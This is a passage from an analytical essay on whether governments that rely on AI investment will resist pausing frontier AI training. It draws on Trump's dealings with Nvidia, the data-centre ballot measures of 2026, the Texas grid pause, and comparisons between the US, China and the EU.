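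Industry access to the White House cannot simply explain the September refusal, because the industry was divided. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported some form of slowdown. Nvidia and Broadcom, which supply the hardware, opposed it or played it down. On 14 September Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, live on stage at a conference, and Huang promised him, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." Trump thus sided with a chip supplier he was close to, against most of the companies that build frontier models. But he had dismissed the danger days before the call, so Huang may only have reinforced his existing view.

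Trump and his allies also distrusted the companies that wanted to slow down. David Sacks suspected them of "regulatory capture", meaning they wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. He added that they had selfish reasons for caution, because they could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Trump argued almost the opposite, that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat for refusing to let the Defense Department use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

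This distrust may explain the hostile reception of the proposal, but it does not explain why Trump dismissed extinction fears before the executives made the proposal. His attitude to Amodei also changed. On 23 November Trump praised him and said the Justice Department might intervene if AI companies went too fast, without explaining what "too fast" meant. That is closer to accepting a slowdown than anything he said in September, but a passing remark in an interview about Nvidia is weak evidence of a new policy.

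### Trump's own Nvidia shares

Trump may have made money from Huang's return. His financial disclosures suggest he could have held up to 370,000 Nvidia shares on 30 September, according to Mediafax, which cites the *Financial Times*. Nvidia rose about $39 a share on 23 November, so a holding of that size would have gained about $15 million that day. He may have held fewer shares, or sold them before then.

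Huang testified that he had not known about Trump's stake and did not think Trump expected anything in return for his help, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. His testimony rules out very little, since Trump would have benefited from a higher share price even without a bargain with Huang.

Trump's Nvidia shares gave him a personal reason to dislike a slowdown in September, when Nvidia fell 3.4%. Concern for the national market would lead him to act the same way, so his actions cannot show which mattered more. His motive matters for the dependence argument. If he acted because the economy needed Nvidia, a later president would face similar pressure, but if he acted mainly to protect his own money, a president without Nvidia shares might not.

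### How far the Nvidia case applies to a pause

Trump's decision to protect a company's share price in November was different from refusing a pause. Restoring Huang required no new law or public money, and Trump did not think it made anyone less safe. A government considering a pause has to weigh the certainty of market losses against a danger it considers serious. Trump has never had to make that choice about frontier AI in general, because he does not believe in the danger.

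Trump has accepted some disruption when he saw a specific threat. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, Garekar reports. It had to use export-control law because Congress had passed no law on AI safety. The ban cost the economy far less than a general halt would, since it affected only one company, which was already in conflict with the administration, and customers could turn to its competitors. But it suggests that Trump's decisions depend on how dangerous he thinks AI is, as well as on the economic cost.

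The November episode strengthens one part of the dependence argument, the structural power of investors. Trump intervened three weeks after an election, so he was not trying to win an imminent vote, and by his own account falling share prices probably influenced him. If a pause caused a similar fall, he would face the same pressure to end it early, even if he had supported it at first.

Investors cannot be sure that Huang will remain Nvidia's CEO. At a closed session on 1 December, he frustrated House members by repeatedly saying that he did not know or could not recall, and the company's general counsel contradicted him the next day, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). An analyst quoted in CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* said the Senate hearing had raised doubts about whether his reinstatement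 would last. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised their own investigation.

At the end of November, Amodei moved from asking for cooperation to proposing a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, and Trump agrees with him on that.

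## Comparing governments that rely on AI more and less

If reliance on AI investment discourages pauses, governments that rely on it less should be more willing to restrict AI. Governments relied on it little in 2023, before it became large. The European Union and China still rely on it less than the United States does, and American states and towns differ in how much they earn from data centres.

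### How governments answered the 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter asking for a six-month training pause. No government ordered a pause, though several acted on AI in other ways over the following months.

President Biden said on 4 April that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous, and that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe before releasing them. In July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but did not require them to get permission. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a hearing on AI in May, argued against a moratorium, saying other countries would not stop.

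The British government published its white paper on AI on 29 March, as the letter was making headlines. Ministers chose a "pro-innovation approach" with no new AI law at first. In November they hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The participants agreed to study the risks together but did not agree to limit training.

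Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote in April that they shared the signatories' concern about the speed of progress but disagreed with some of the more alarming claims. They asked for an international summit and kept working on the Act. In the same month, Chinese officials drafted rules requiring companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The final version, from July, exempted research that companies do not offer to the public, so the rules did not restrict training.

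Italy went furthest when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. This stopped inference but not training, and the authority acted because of privacy concerns and the lack of age checks. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate. The authority was an independent regulator and was not accountable for economic growth.

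AI was still a small part of the American economy in 2023, when private investment in American AI companies was $67 billion, or about a quarter of 1% of GDP, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The boom had barely begun, so Biden could not have been protecting it, which shows that a government can refuse a pause without relying on AI investment. But he and other leaders may have been protecting growth they hoped for, as the British white paper suggests.

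The proposed pause would also have cost the economy little, because only a few laboratories could have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 within six months, and existing services would have stayed online. In a YouGov poll that April, 69% of American adults supported it. A government that rejects a popular measure with a low economic cost probably has other reasons, such as doubts about the danger, fear of foreign rivals, or the lack of any way to check what companies are training.

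Those reasons may matter less now. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown, which made the danger harder to dismiss. Investment had also grown so much that governments' reliance on it could prevent a pause even if the original objections disappeared.

### The United States, China and the European Union

China's government made AI part of its plans for economic growth earlier than most other governments. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new engine of economic development. It wanted the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan, about 7% of China's 2025 GDP.

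In August 2025, the State Council set more detailed goals in its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative. It wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" is meant to be an important source of growth. Officials expect this growth to come largely from using AI in industry, farming, services and government. Much of it could continue if frontier training halted, as long as businesses could still use existing models.

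China currently relies on AI investment much less than these ambitions suggest. Bank of America analysts forecast in mid-2025 that China would spend 600 to 700 billion yuan on AI that year, including state spending. That is just under 0.5% of GDP and 48% more than in 2024. Before subtracting imports, the increase would have added about 0.15 percentage points to economic growth of about 5%. In the United States, AI investment has recently added about 0.7 points to growth of a little over 2%. Chinese households also keep far less of their wealth in shares than American households do.

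If the full €200 billion in the EU's InvestAI plan arrived over five years, it would amount to roughly 0.2% of EU GDP a year.

| | AI investment as a share of GDP | Binding national or EU rules for frontier models | Halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 2% (2026) | No general safety law | None |
| China | Just under 0.5% (2025 forecast) | Security assessment before public release | None |
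| European Union | About 0.2% a year, if InvestAI meets its target in five years | Risk assessment and incident reporting for the largest models | None |

The investment figures cover different years and kinds of spending, but the gap is too wide for these differences to change the ranking. Even if China's spending as a share of GDP has doubled since 2025, it is still only half the American level.

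The EU has the strictest law aimed at frontier models. Under the AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must normally assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Consistent with the dependence argument, the EU also has the least AI investment, while the United States has the most investment and the loosest federal rules.

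But other explanations fit equally well. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the present boom, and Europe already had a tradition of strict technology regulation. Most frontier developers are American, so much of the cost of the EU's rules falls on foreign companies. China's assessments help the Communist Party control the answers the public gets from chatbots, a purpose that has little to do with the dangers of frontier training. The EU has postponed some of its other AI requirements to protect competitiveness, even though AI has contributed little to its growth so far.

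The three governments do not differ on a halt to training. China is the most informative case because it has frontier developers but AI contributes fairly little to its growth. In September 2025 Chinese experts, guided by the country's internet regulator, published a safety framework that warned about humans losing control of AI. Yet a year later the foreign ministry dismissed calls to curb AI development as fearmongering. Its officials may fear that a halt would preserve the American lead, or they may care more about the growth they expect from AI than the growth it already provides.

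The EU could ban frontier training at little cost to its economy, but a ban would prevent little of this training because companies do most of it elsewhere. The same is true of most countries with little AI investment, so their failure to impose a ban is poor evidence of what they would do if a ban could work.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters in ten US states favoured limits in 40 of the 41 local data-centre measures on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that favoured development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for projects such as data centres.

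More than half of the full and partial bans were in Ohio. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the most common approach, especially in the Midwest, was to cap a data centre's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. This allows an ordinary data centre but rules out a large AI campus. Voters in one place in Kansas approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

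Other measures were much weaker. Some were moratoriums of about 180 days, and state laws often protect already approved projects. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed letting the city council approve AI data centres, but the vote was only advisory, according to Miller (2026) in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) is misleading because the votes were local and most did not impose a full ban.

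Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data-centre development. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, instrumental power helped the industry little in these votes. But the places that voted were not typical. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, so many places already had an organised opposition.

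FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that President Trump warned that communities that reject data centres would become "backwards and poor". Voters evidently either did not believe him or thought that the projects would mainly benefit other people.

### The Texas pause

Texas has more data-centre investment to lose than most states. Industry forecasters think it could overtake Virginia as a data-centre hub by 2030, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. Yet on 3 August 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre applying for a grid connection before any of them could proceed. Companies had to disclose their owners, public subsidies, power and water use, and plans to protect neighbours.

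Abbott ordered a second pause in September, this time on environmental permits. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes the two.

| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 3 August | 21 September |
| What stopped | The first group study of large power users, and approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more | Environmental permits for data centres |
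| Status at the end of November | No public sign that it had ended | Over since 16 November |

Linklaters' *USA: Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that the grid pause did not affect data centres already operating. The pause also exempted projects that supply all their own power and projects outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Companies could therefore keep training and running models in Texas, and some could keep building data centres.

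The pause also delayed fewer real projects than the size of the queue suggests. Companies had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. In September ERCOT provisionally placed only 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) in its top category and excluded another 373 (302.2 gigawatts) from the group study. The head of the utility regulator had said that much of the demand would never appear.

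Abbott presented the pause as compatible with growth. In his letter to the agencies, quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), he wrote that Texas could protect its electricity and water "while also creating the jobs" that come with technology investment. His critics thought the pause was mostly for show. The state's Republican agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called it "all hat and no cattle".

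The permit pause gave the critics some support. Campaign groups cited in La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* said officials cleared some construction permits despite Abbott's order. The state's environmental agency then resumed its normal reviews more than three weeks before ERCOT was due to report its findings. Kern (2026), citing Politico, writes in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* that the first permit after the pause appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

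By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer pause. Her victory suggests that supporting a stricter limit did not seriously hurt her candidacy, even in a state with a large data-centre industry. It does not prove that her position won her votes, because Democrats did well across the country.

In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Jacobs describes the Texas measure as narrower. New York has a smaller data-centre industry than Texas, so the difference fits the argument that governments are less willing to restrict an industry they depend on. Party politics could also explain the difference, since Democrats govern New York and are generally more willing to regulate business.

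### Who pays for data centres and who gains

Residents near a data centre may face higher electricity bills, noise and competition for water, while much of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones that people he visited almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Data centres are more likely to be in communities of color, according to the same article, so some residents see them as the latest of many polluting projects.

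Local gains can still be large. In Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and Oracle have a Stargate campus, Oracle expects the city to collect about $30 million a year even after a tax reduction, or about $230 for each of its roughly 130,000 residents. Kern reports that sales tax revenue was also up 34% in the first part of 2026.

But rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%. A tenant who used to pay $1,000 a month would now pay almost $6,000 more a year, many times their share of the new tax revenue. Kern does not establish how much of the increase is due to the campus. The extra rent also goes to landlords as income. Estimates of permanent jobs range from about 100 to Oracle's figure of 1,000.

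The state government may receive less of the money because Texas exempts data centres from some sales taxes. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress* (2026) reports that the projected cost of the exemption has grown from $14.6 million for 2014–2015 to $3.3 billion for 2028–2029. In June Abbott had already told regulators to make data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they need, so that households would not have to. If companies paid more of these costs, some voters might drop their opposition, which would make a construction limit harder to pass.

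A government that relies heavily on existing data centres may still limit new ones. Loudoun County in Virginia gets almost half of its property tax from data centres, yet its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The pause leaves in place the servers that the county already taxes. It may even help their owners by making existing data centres more valuable, as the National Law Review expects new limits to do.

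### The market fall after the election

Investors took the election results seriously. US share prices rose on Wednesday 4 November, and the S&P 500 had its best day in three months, although Nvidia fell 3.2%. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its biggest fall since Trump's tariff announcement in April 2025, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 3.4%. The S&P 500 was still up 7.4% for the year, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/5/2026* (2026).

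CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* reports that market analysts thought the Democratic victories could strengthen opponents of data centres and slow construction. They were worried about the local measures and about what Congress and the states might do next. The cause is less certain because investors already knew most of the results on Wednesday, a day before the sell-off. AI shares had also been swinging for months over rising borrowing costs, according to Global News' *AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling*.

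The losses were much broader than after Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, when more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. On 5 November every sector of the index was down by midday, and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, closed 4.4% lower. Investors may have feared for the whole economy or sold other shares to cover losses on AI.

Investors did not expect every owner of existing data centres to benefit from a shortage. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were down 12.1% by midday. Shareholders apparently cared more about the growth it might lose than about the higher prices it could charge.

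The difference between the two days suggests investors feared limits on construction more than a slowdown in development. But the comparison is uneven, because in September Trump had already dismissed the case for a slowdown, while in November voters had just elected politicians who might impose construction limits.

### Why a data-centre limit differs from a training halt

A town that rejects a data centre gives up local revenue but has almost no effect on the national economy. A $1 billion project is about 0.15% of what the largest American technology companies expect to spend on compute in 2026, and the developer may build it elsewhere. Residents can vote against the project without giving up the AI shares in their pensions. A national halt to frontier training would affect every developer at once, so voters could not avoid the losses.

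The reasons for the two measures also differ. A training halt would do little about the electricity bills, water use and noise that local voters objected to, because existing data centres would keep running. Its main benefit would be a lower risk of a disaster that many people doubt will happen.

In one respect, though, the local votes are a harder test of the dependence argument than a national decision. The political scientist Paul Peterson argued in *City Limits* (1981) that cities must favour development because companies can easily move from one city to another. In nearly every 2026 contest, voters accepted the risk that companies would go elsewhere. This is good evidence that promised investment does not always outweigh other interests, although those voters risked much less than a president would by halting frontier training.

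California provides a closer comparison because its legislature has passed two bills on frontier models themselves, though neither would have halted training. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed the first, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. His veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's budget depends on AI shares more visibly than any other state's, and the state accepted frontier regulation only after lawmakers had removed the more demanding duties.
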